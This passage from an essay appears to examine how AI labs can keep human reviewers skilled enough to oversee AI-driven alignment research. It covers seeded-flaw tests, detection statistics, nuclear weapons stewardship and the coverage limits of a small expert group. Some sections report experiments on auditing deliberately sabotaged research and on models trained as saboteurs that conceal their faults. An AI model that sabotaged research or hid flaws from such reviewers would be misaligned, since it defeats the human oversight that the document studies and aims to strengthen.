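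Like the practice exercises, the test needs sound studies, which are hard to find. Wolfe notes that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. Most real studies have some blemish, so the instructions must specify how serious a flaw has to be to count. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to ignore small, reasonable errors that left the main conclusion unchanged. If reviewers report a serious flaw that nobody planted, a panel should decide whether it is real before counting it against them.

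Reviewers then judge each study without using AI or reading an AI review. They decide whether the conclusion holds and, if it doesn't, name the flaw and propose a fix, because a reviewer can distrust a bad study for the wrong reason. Some months later they take the test again with new studies. Half the reviewers should start with one set of studies and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a loss of skill.

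### Separating skill from readiness to object

Psychologists commonly score such tests with a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of flawed studies in which the reviewer finds the flaw, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound studies that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who guesses will have equal rates on average, and a d′ of zero. (A rate of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite z, so testers often add half a case to each count and one case to each total.)

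A reviewer who finds the flaw in 16 of 20 flawed studies and wrongly rejects 4 of 20 sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. If the same reviewer a year later finds the flaw in only 12 of 20 flawed studies and still wrongly rejects 4 of 20 sound ones, d′ falls to 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.09.

But if the reviewer had wrongly rejected only one sound study the second time, d′ would have been 1.90, higher than at the start. The reviewer would have found fewer flaws because they were more reluctant to object, not because their judgment was weaker. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, prefer measures like d′ to the hit rate for this reason. When no test image was on the screen, some of the 333 airport screeners they studied never raised the alarm, and one raised it 19% of the time.

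### How many flaws a test needs

The fall from 16 flaws to 12 looks serious, but it could easily be chance. A standard comparison of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.17, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 80% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flawed studies in each period must be

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)²

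which comes to 82 after rounding up. (The 0.7 is the average of the two hit rates.) Detecting the fall in d′ itself takes even more, about 175 flawed and 175 sound studies per period, because the false-alarm rate is also uncertain.

The sample practice schedule included six past studies a quarter, about four of them flawed. At that pace, one researcher would take five years to judge 82 flawed studies, and another five to judge a second set for comparison. Ten researchers would need about two quarters for each set. Their pooled results could show that the group had declined, but not which members had. Planting several flaws in each study would raise the count faster, but the extra flaws would add less information than flaws in separate studies. Wolfe describes a well-known effect in radiology in which finding one abnormality makes people less likely to report a second.

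A laboratory can also keep a running tally instead of waiting for a fixed number of studies. Okumura's team used one such method, cumulative summation, to track doctors' detection of adenomas. In a simple version for reviewers, the tally starts at zero, goes up by two for each flaw missed and down by one for each flaw found, and never drops below zero. The laboratory investigates when the tally reaches eight. A reviewer who still found 80% of flaws would trigger a needless investigation about once every 254 flawed studies on average. One who had slipped to 60% would trigger an investigation after about 23. If the laboratory investigated at six instead, it would catch the decline after about 15 flawed studies, but it would investigate needlessly once every 91.

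*Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls cumulative summation independent of sample size, but this is true only in the sense that the number of cases doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Under the sample schedule, one person would still need nearly a year and a half to review twenty-three flawed studies. The simple tally also depends on knowing that the reviewer started at about 80%. False alarms need a separate tally, because otherwise a reviewer could avoid being flagged by rejecting every study.

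### Journal reviewers and airport screeners

A low score on a test with planted errors doesn't show that a reviewer has lost skill, because medical reviewers did poorly on such tests long before they had AI to rely on. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers.

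Some reviewers may have seen more errors than they reported. One wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws in a BMJ test paper and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. Richard Smith, who edited the BMJ at the time, replied there that he doubted many others had done the same. Schroter's results lend his view some support. If reviewers mostly stopped once they had enough reasons to reject a paper, those who didn't reject it should have listed more errors than those who did, but they listed fewer. A laboratory can avoid this ambiguity by asking reviewers to list every serious flaw they find.

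The BMJ trial also shows why one test soon after training isn't enough. According to a summary on ASAPbio, reviewers who had received short training found significantly more major errors soon afterward than those who hadn't, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

Airports have collected far more data. Many X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener notices, and give immediate feedback. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They also analysed covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of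 passing a covert test, so the image scores are useful. But screeners detected inserted images more often than smuggled items. Reviewers would probably also catch planted flaws more often than real ones, which would make planted flaws better for comparing reviewers or following a trend than for estimating how many real flaws get through.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many images are needed to tell screeners apart by skill. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups, as long as the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which took 214 images on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481. Nobody knows the equivalent numbers for research reviewers, but a manager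 who penalized someone for their score on a test with only 20 planted flaws would be relying heavily on luck.

A test can also be so easy that it doesn't distinguish between people's skill levels. Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. With a standard set of images that most people found easy, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. With a harder set, used for checked luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

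### Auditors of AI safety research

The experiment by Shenoy and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, most closely resembles the work of alignment reviewers. It used ten new research questions, with one honest study of each and 12 sabotaged versions in total. The auditors completed 104 audits, with access to the code, the data and a log of the work, and could run their own experiments. When an audit of a sabotaged study and an audit of an honest one were picked at random, the auditor of the sabotaged study was more suspicious only 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance.

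Auditors did worse at working out what was wrong. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of their opportunities and missed it completely in 74%. Sixteen of the 33 flaws went entirely unidentified. In one study, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none found the other two.

If the auditors had rejected every study they gave at least a 54% chance of being sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged studies and wrongly rejected 31% of the honest ones. That is a d′ of about 0.5, less than half that of the imaginary reviewer after a bad year. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of studies were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits reporting at least a 50% chance of sabotage would be of sabotaged studies.

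These results don't show that the auditors had lost any skill, because nobody had tested them before and their experience varied. One expert had designed all the flaws to escape notice, so the auditors might do better at finding honest mistakes. They might do worse without AI, but the experiment provides little evidence about this because each auditor received two AI-written audits of the study and could consult AI assistants.

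The best AI models probably outperformed the people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, working alone and unable to run experiments, fully identified 32% of the flaws, though its lead over the people could be chance. People fully identified one flaw that none of the nine AI models found even in part, and some models found flaws that every person had missed. This somewhat supports keeping human reviewers alongside AI ones, and suggests that a person's overall score matters less than the flaws they catch that the AI misses.

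### When flaws are rare

Shenoy's auditors knew that each study had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Serious flaws may be much rarer in ordinary work, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that found the same effect in specialists, who missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a test set where cancer was common.

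The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many of the misses disappear when people can correct a hasty answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to wandering attention. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that false alarms usually fall along with hits, which suggests that people also require more evidence before they report a target. Someone who spends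 two hours on a study is unlikely to miss a flaw by answering too hastily, but wandering attention and a higher bar for evidence could easily affect research review. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do.

An announced test in which half the studies are flawed will therefore probably overstate how well reviewers do on an ordinary day. A laboratory could instead slip studies with planted flaws into the normal review queue, as the airport in Buser's study did with fake threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, 82 flaws would take more than 2,800 reviews, so most teams could manage only occasional checks. Staff should know that these checks happen, and someone must keep a list of every planted flaw and withdraw each flawed study before anyone relies on it.

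Using both tests can help distinguish lost skill from lost attention, which the colonoscopy studies could not do. A reviewer who does well when warned but misses similar flaws in the queue probably needs a lighter workload or more breaks. One who fails both tests needs practice.

Planting flaws might also make reviewers more alert, but the evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

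### New flaws and familiar tests

When inserted targets do help, they mostly help people find targets of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and gave feedback. The students then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials. In a second experiment the target could be a T or an O, and how much students improved at finding each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at shapes like the target they had practised on, but did not search any more of the display.

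Even experts can overlook obvious things they don't expect. Wolfe describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans. Twenty of the 24 radiologists, who were looking for small white nodules, did not report it.

A laboratory can estimate how well reviewers handle unfamiliar kinds of flaws by withholding whole categories until the reviewers are tested on them. Only a reviewer's first result in each category counts, since the category is no longer new after that. Researchers from other fields could invent some of the flaws, since they are less likely to share the team's assumptions.

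Reviewers may also come to remember the test items. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over the four years, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 because more screeners scored close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. They advise replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

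Reviewers can also sometimes tell that a flaw was planted. At one airport, screeners thought about a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic. Reviewers might similarly notice that a paragraph with a planted error reads differently from the rest of the paper. One precaution is to have the same person or AI model make harmless edits to the sound studies, so that reviewers can't use signs of editing to identify the flawed ones.

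### Questions with no agreed answer

A seeded error has to be one that everyone would accept as an error once they saw it. Many of the hardest judgments in alignment research, such as whether an honesty test's results apply at all to a more capable model, don't have answers that clear. Experts could decide the right answers instead. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, two experienced assessors did this for 119 real reports of medical trials. Junior reviewers with an online checklist judged 6.39 of nine points correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. But the assessors only had to decide whether each report was complete and whether its main outcome had changed. Experts could all agree on what a result implies and still be wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues fear.

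Testing reviewers on results that researchers later overturned is a partial solution. The reviewer reads each study as it stood before anyone found the problem, mixed with studies of the same age that survived serious attempts to refute them. These flaws are realistic, because they fooled competent people. But the collection grows slowly and leaves out every error that nobody has found yet. Well-read reviewers may also remember which results were overturned.

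A laboratory could also create cases where it knows the answer in advance. Treutlein's team knew which models were saboteurs because Anthropic had trained them. The laboratory could give reviewers a file of evidence about each such model and ask for an overall verdict, which would test how well they combine evidence as well as how well they spot single errors. For the test to be realistic, the models would have to conceal their faults, and the laboratory would need many more than five of them.

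Reviewers' practice predictions could also serve as a test of skill, but even active researchers find it hard to predict results. Before six of the honest studies in Shenoy's experiment, three or four researchers predicted the main findings. Weighted by each question's importance, their predictions were fully right about 40% of the time and wrong about 33%. The AI models did about as well. A reviewer's record may therefore depend a lot on luck, and a laboratory would have to collect many predictions before drawing any conclusion.

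### Testing before the skill is gone

The best time to test reviewers is before they hand over hands-on work to AI, because a later score means little without an earlier one to compare it with. Many researchers have already passed that point, but testing them now would still give a baseline for measuring any further decline. New staff should take the test when they join.

A laboratory could also find out whether practice helps by randomly choosing half of its reviewers to start the practice schedule now and the other half to start six months later. It would test everyone at the start and again just before the second group begins, then compare the two groups. This would be more convincing than comparing reviewers who still run experiments with those who stopped, since the ones who still run them may always have been better at both experiments and reviewing. A small team would have to run several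 rounds to get a clear answer.

For newcomers who have always worked with agents, a laboratory needs a fixed standard instead, such as the score that experienced researchers reach on the same studies. It is therefore urgent to test those researchers while their experience of running experiments is still recent, and to keep some test studies unused for people who join later. Old studies will gradually become less suitable as models and methods change, so a low score on them could eventually show only that a reviewer never needed to learn the research methods of 2026.

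## How nuclear weapons laboratories kept expertise without testing

Nuclear weapons designers lost the best test of their judgment in 1992, when the United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons underground. The government kept its weapons, so designers at its two design laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, still had to judge whether each type would work. They are the closest historical case of an expert cadre, a small group kept highly skilled so that it can oversee work that most people no longer do, though even these designers could no longer do all of that work.

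Nuclear tests had never answered every question about how the weapons would perform. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), which Congress set up, notes that the United States only once tried to test a ballistic missile all the way from launch to nuclear explosion, in 1962. Designers mostly combined partial tests with laboratory experiments and calculations. But nuclear explosions showed whether their predictions were accurate. Congress told the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, to find a way to maintain the weapons without nuclear explosions. The resulting program, stockpile stewardship, relies on simulation, non-nuclear experiments and close study of aging weapons.

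### What designers could not write down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put fully into words, and perhaps can't. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. Tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person, and it can disappear if one generation stops practising before the next has learned. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that weapons design depends on it. They thought that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, people would partly have to reinvent them, even if they still had the old drawings.

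Their evidence came partly from interviews with nearly 50 current and retired weapons laboratory staff, which MacKenzie (1996) also reports in *Knowing Machines*. The designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines but did not fully trust them. One said the programs explained 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50%. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if the energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore adjusted the programs to fit past tests and used their own judgment about which parts to believe.

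That judgment took a long time to acquire. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and one interviewee counted only about 50 good designers in the country in the late 1980s. Younger designers took their simulations to senior colleagues who had been through many tests. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Designers also had to decide whether small defects mattered. For each type of weapon, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 reports a month of parts with a nick or a scratch.

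Many of these designers opposed a test ban, which gave them a reason to stress how much their judgment depended on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

The early spread of nuclear weapons makes it likely that written knowledge wasn't enough to build a bomb, but it doesn't show how much unwritten knowledge mattered. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet took four years to build a close copy, slightly longer than the original project had taken. They also had to produce the plutonium, which makes the delay weaker evidence that the description wasn't enough. The Livermore laboratory had American supplies of nuclear material and access to Los Alamos's records, but its first two tests, in 1953, failed. It had deliberately chosen a different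 design, however, so these failures don't show how hard it would have been to copy the old one.

An earlier pause in testing bears more directly on what happened after 1992. During a three-year moratorium that began in 1958, designers had less evidence that they were right, yet they relied more on their programs and trusted them more, especially as some senior staff left. One interviewee recalled that people started "to lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated one effect of aging, the decay of the radioactive gas tritium, which many weapons use to strengthen the explosion.

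### An aging workforce

A more basic problem by the late 1990s was that the laboratories had hired few people to learn from the experienced designers. The Chiles Commission, informally named after its chairman, the retired admiral Henry Chiles, spent a year investigating. It spoke to more than 1,000 staff in about 75 groups and received 5,733 completed surveys.

More than 34% of the scientists, engineers and technicians in the weapons program were over 50, compared with slightly over 20% of scientists and engineers nationally. At Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60% of the designers were between 50 and 65. The program's eight sites had cut about 23% of their workforce since 1993, largely by hiring little and encouraging older staff to retire early. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for weapons work while more than 400 left. At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee,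 which makes weapon parts, 60 people joined the weapons program and more than 1,200 left.

The commission warned of a "crisis of talent" within 15 years unless hiring picked up, though it said the program was not then in crisis. A designer needed at least five years alongside experienced colleagues to become independent, so the laboratories had to hire successors well before those colleagues retired. The laboratories might also have too few experienced people to teach many newcomers at once. Los Alamos and Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts, had each recently started a formal course, but nobody had yet measured whether either worked.

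The commission suggested bringing retired designers back as teachers and reviewers. It also proposed a paid reserve of former staff who would return for a week or two each year and do real work alongside current employees. Some current staff complained that retirees too often wanted to do the work themselves, which would defeat the purpose of training current staff.

Recruitment also depended on whether people thought the work had a future. Many staff doubted that the government would stay committed to it, while private companies were competing hard for engineers and programmers. Two years later, a stockpile review panel chaired by John Foster (2001) still found "deep morale and personnel problems".

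### Practice without nuclear explosions

Simulation gave designers plenty of calculations to do, but the 1958 moratorium had shown that people can come to trust a simulation too much when nothing checks it. Non-nuclear experiments provide a partial check. Researchers at one Los Alamos facility set off mock weapon parts, with another metal in place of plutonium, inside a steel vessel and take X-ray images as the metal flows. The images can reveal a mistake in how a program models the implosion, but they can't show how the nuclear explosion would go.

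These experiments can also be slow and infrequent. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes one that took eight years. At another facility, in September 2025, researchers took a rapid series of images of plutonium responding to a shock, which nobody had done there since 2007. Someone who joined that team in 2008 would have waited 17 years to see such an experiment. A program can keep its equipment and budget and still give people few chances to learn from surprising results.

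Designers can also practise on old tests, because the outcomes are already known. The commission wanted new designers to investigate unexplained results from past explosions. More recently, scientists used newly found documents and modern methods to reanalyse the first nuclear test, in 1945, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Information Issue* (2021). Los Alamos has also built an AI search tool that covers more than two million of its documents. The tool can recover only what people wrote down, and its technical lead says most of those who produced the laboratory's 80 years of information have gone.

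Design exercises let staff practice more of the whole process. The commission praised a project with the Navy that took engineers through almost every step of designing a warhead system and fitting its parts together. It also recommended regular checks of whether staff could still conduct a nuclear test if the government ordered one, since the permitted experiments used only some of the necessary skills. The exercises apparently did not preserve everything. Scheber and Harvey write that assessments over two decades repeatedly found the country's readiness to design and produce new warheads deficient. Readiness depends on factories as well as skills, so this finding doesn't show that designers' judgment had declined.

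The commission thought review by other experts now had to take on "the full burden" of checking designers' competence. It wanted Los Alamos and Livermore, longtime rivals, to assess weapons independently and criticize each other's work. It also wanted reviewers to include people with experience of real tests, and not to be directly involved in the work they judged. The laboratories had begun to cooperate more, but still had difficulty sharing weapons information.

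Even a competent review helps only if someone acts on it. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined the refurbishment of the B61 bomb. Some tests of the refurbished bomb failed, and Livermore's reviewers and the Air Force recommended delaying production for more testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, went ahead with production to meet its schedule. It agreed to further tests, but planned to finish them only after the bombs were back in service.

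The Air Force had its own officer overseeing the work, but Air Force officials told GAO that this officer lacked the expertise to oversee it properly and had not alerted them to significant concerns about the testing. Livermore's reviewers had the expertise but couldn't stop production. An AI company could have the same problem if its best reviewers could advise against a release but not stop it, or if the manager who received their advice could not understand it.

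### The material that nobody could remake

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and later closed the plant. In 2000, when the government began planning to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. According to the Government Accountability Office, the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left.

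NNSA recognized the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise meanwhile in a small pilot plant, and look for a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. The agency stopped funding the pilot work after 2003 to pay for more urgent programs, and resumed it only in 2004. It did not develop a substitute until late in the program. Solving the production problems cost $69 million, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late.

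Engineers had a promising process by March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. Another intensive effort failed before they found a method that worked. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* links to a 2009 Los Alamos article that traced the trouble to a missing impurity, which the original ingredients had contained and modern purification removed. The earlier workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes of what they thought they were doing might have left it out. The Finnish accountants had a similar problem, because their old software made an adjustment they didn't know about.

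People disagree about what went wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group, argues that GAO's audit shows bad management rather than a lack of technical expertise. But NNSA said in a reply, which the Center published, that retirements had made it harder to restart production. Both explanations are probably right. Staff had lost the knowledge, as GAO found, and poor management used up the time they needed to recover it. NNSA also said that it had solved the problem and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

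The Fogbank episode is good evidence that an organization can lose practical knowledge within about two decades and recover it at some expense. It is weaker evidence about the loss of judgment. Engineers knew they had failed to reproduce Fogbank, a manufactured material, because batches did not pass their tests. If designers became worse at judging whether an aging weapon would work, no similar test would reveal the decline.

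### Whether judgment has held up

No independent assessment published between 2020 and 2026 appears to show whether current weapons designers have as good judgment as their predecessors. The 2026 issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine describes archives, mentoring and new forms of training, and the head of the laboratory's data division stresses the need to pass on tacit knowledge deliberately. This shows that the laboratory takes the problem seriously, but it is the laboratory's own account and includes no evidence of how good its staff's judgment is.

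Almost none of the original experts are left. The designers who were between 50 and 65 when the commission reported would now be between 77 and 92. Someone who was 30 at the last American test is now 64. Soon, everyone who decides whether a weapon still works will have learned from colleagues and experiments, without ever having seen a nuclear test prove their own prediction wrong.

The laboratories could partly measure younger designers' expertise by giving them the plans for an old test and asking them to predict its result without seeing it. This would work only if nobody had used the test to adjust the simulation programs, because otherwise the programs would return the known answer. The findings would probably be secret. Without such evidence, the lack of a known failure is only weak reassurance, because nobody has exploded a weapon to check.

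### How far the comparison carries

Like the weapons designers, alignment researchers have to infer from safer experiments how a system would behave when it could do serious harm. The designers' experience suggests that making such inferences requires people whose predictions have often been proved wrong, and that a company should start training their successors while those people are still doing the work. It also suggests that archives and simulations supplement experienced people but don't replace them.

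The weapons laboratories had a great advantage because their weapons barely changed. A designer in 2010 could still use what a colleague had learned about the same warhead in 1985. AI models change every few months, so many generations of them would pass during the five years a weapons designer spent as an apprentice. Few alignment researchers have five years of experience to pass on, and the researchers in the August study averaged half that.

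The laboratories also had a single customer, the government. The stewardship program's plans assumed a budget of about $4.5 billion a year for ten years, and the government could tell both laboratories to check each other's work. Even so, they struggled to share information. AI companies compete for customers and guard their methods, so they have more reason to withhold evidence from one another, and they have no common owner who could overrule them.

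The biggest difference between weapons designers and alignment researchers is that no machine took over the designers' work. A law and a change of policy ended their tests, but they went on doing calculations, planning experiments and arguing about the results. So their history can't show whether people keep their judgment when AI does all of that for them. Alignment researchers do seem to have an opportunity the designers lacked, because nobody has forbidden their experiments and small ones can be quick and cheap. Their employers could give them more unexpected results to learn from in a month than some weapons designers now get in years.

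## Whether a small group of experts is enough

A company could keep good reviewers without keeping every researcher in practice. A small group of experts could spend most of their time on hands-on research and deep reviews, while everyone else directs AI agents.

### What a cadre would save and what it would risk

Having a small group of experts practise takes much less staff time than having every researcher do so. The sample schedule takes a fifth of a researcher's time, so at a laboratory with 200 alignment researchers it would take up the equivalent of 40 full-time jobs, compared with ten for a group of ten experts. The experts could also practise far more than their colleagues, so they would keep much more of their skill.

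Some judgments also matter much more than others. Agents may run thousands of experiments between releases, but a company decides only a few times a year whether a new model is safe enough to release. Africa suggests, with low confidence, hiring many people with good judgment. That supports paying for experts, but not necessarily keeping their number small. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) comes closer to supporting a small group. It argues that scientists need not understand every technical detail of every AI system, just as experimenters don't understand every transistor in their instruments.

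The US Navy already relies on selected experts for some decisions. Its "technical warrant holders" each certify, within one field, that a submarine design is safe, feasible and affordable, according to *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a study by the research organization RAND.

But a small group also concentrates the risk of error. If ten experts overlook something, nobody else at the company may be able to catch it. Their colleagues would get worse at recognizing odd results and passing them on, so the experts would lose one of their best guides to where to look. The managers who act on the experts' advice might not notice if that advice got worse.

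### How much ten people can see

Reviewers were scarce even before AI agents began producing research. Submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, grew 10.4-fold from 2014 to 2024 without matching growth in reviewers, according to *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026).

A cadre could face a worse imbalance. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 outputs a week and that ten experts each do two deep reviews, so they see 20 of the 1,000. Suppose also that 2% of the outputs contain a certain flaw, that an expert who reviews one of these spots the flaw 60% of the time, and that the experts choose what to review at random. All of these numbers are assumptions. The chance of catching the flaw at least once in n reviews is

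1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.6)ⁿ

This comes to 21% in one week and 91% in ten weeks. The table shows how these figures change under other assumptions, including a hit rate of 17%, the share of planted flaws that auditors fully identified in Shenoy's sabotage experiment.

| Experts | Flaws each expert spots | Outputs reviewed that have the flaw | Caught within one week | Caught within ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
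| 10 | 60% | 2% | 21% | 91% |
| 10 | 30% | 2% | 11% | 70% |
| 10 | 17% | 2% | 7% | 49% |
| 20 | 60% | 2% | 38% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 71% | Over 99% |

Losing half of the experts' skill does about as much damage as losing half of the experts. Choosing outputs that are more likely to be flawed helps more than hiring more experts. If the flaw were five times as common in the outputs they picked, the experts would catch it within a week 71% of the time, while doubling their number would raise the chance only to 38%. But they can pick such outputs only if something about the flawed work looks suspicious.

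The total of 1,000 outputs a week affects how much flawed work gets through, though not these chances. The experts need 83 reviews on average to catch the flaw for the first time, which takes about four weeks. By then the agents have produced about 80 flawed outputs, or about 800 if they produce 10,000 outputs a week.

Catching a recurring flaw once may be enough, because people can then have agents search all the other work for it. A flaw that occurs in only one of the week's 1,000 outputs is much harder to catch. The chance that an expert reviews that output and spots the flaw is 2% × 60%, or 1.2%. Raising that chance to 50% would take 417 experts doing 833 reviews a week. Random checks by a small group of experts can therefore reveal recurring flaws, but they are very unlikely to catch a single serious mistake.

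### Reviewers who miss the same things

Having several experts review the same study can reduce the chance of missing a flaw. If three reviewers each catch 60% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only about 6% (0.4³), so together they catch about 94%. If they all miss the same flaws, together they catch 60%, the same as one reviewer.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone trained at a certain company, and that each reviewer there still catches 60% of all flaws. Three of them together would catch just under 70%, and even ten could not catch more than 70%. Adding one outsider who also catches 60% but doesn't share these blind spots would raise the original three reviewers' total to 88%.

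Experts at one company could easily share blind spots, since they may have learned from the same senior colleagues and the same failed experiments. They are also under pressure from an employer that wants to release its model. The Navy deals with this kind of pressure by making program managers answer for cost and schedule while separate technical staff decide whether the design is acceptable. RAND counts this separation among the strengths of the Navy's system. It protects experts from pressure to approve a design, but it does not help them see flaws they were never trained to look for.

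AI tools could make the experts' mistakes even more alike. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns that researchers who lose their skills may have to rely on AI-generated reviews. If three experts all start from the same AI review, they may all miss whatever it leaves out.

Giving each expert a different model may help less than hoped. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers to read published papers and propose new hypotheses, then estimated how many were distinct using a score that discounts similar answers. For materials science papers, ten proposals from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses, while ten from different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. These results make it more plausible that different models would overlook the same flaws, but they don't show it, because the experiment tested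 ideas for new research. Africa also mentions that Google DeepMind made slow progress on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and others judge the result. One unexpected difficulty was that the juries were too correlated.

The written predictions from the practice schedule would help here too, if the experts made them before talking to one another. Some of the experts should also have trained elsewhere.

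### Replacing the experts who leave

A cadre lasts only if new experts are ready when old ones leave. The number of people it needs in training is roughly

trainees = experts × share leaving each year × years of training ÷ share of trainees who succeed

No turnover figures for alignment researchers appear to exist, so the departure rates in the table are assumptions. The other assumptions are that the group has ten experts, that training takes five years (about as long as a weapons designer needed to become useful), and that half of the trainees become good enough.

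| Experts leaving each year | Trainees needed | Experts left after five years without recruits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5.9 |
| 15% | 15 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 25 | 2.4 |

At a departure rate of 15%, the group needs more trainees than experts. A company that started training replacements only after it noticed a shortage would lose more than half of its experts before the first replacements were ready.

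Specialization makes this worse. Suppose the ten experts cover five specialties, with two people in each. If each expert has a 15% chance of leaving every year and nobody replaces them, a given specialty has a 31% chance of losing both its experts within five years. The chance that at least one of the five specialties loses both is 84%.

It is also unclear where the trainees would come from. Bisht and colleagues warn that handing all research to AI would mean no new human experts are trained. Scientists usually learn by doing beginners' work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* includes in this work apparently routine tasks such as writing code, inspecting data and drafting manuscripts. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) adds that an apprenticeship teaches people what deserves a second look, which is the skill the coverage calculation depends on most. If agents do all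 this work, a company would have to create training jobs whose output it doesn't need.

Training a scientist is a slow investment that pays off over decades, and *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) predicts that the incentive to make it will weaken as AI does more of the work. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) points to law and software development, where automation has already reduced demand for some entry-level workers. These are arguments and analogies, not measurements of what has happened to research careers. Automation could also improve training. In *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter, early-career geoscientists worry about losing supervised practice, but they also say that automating routine work could free time for mentoring and more demanding tasks. That depends on whether employers use the time that way.

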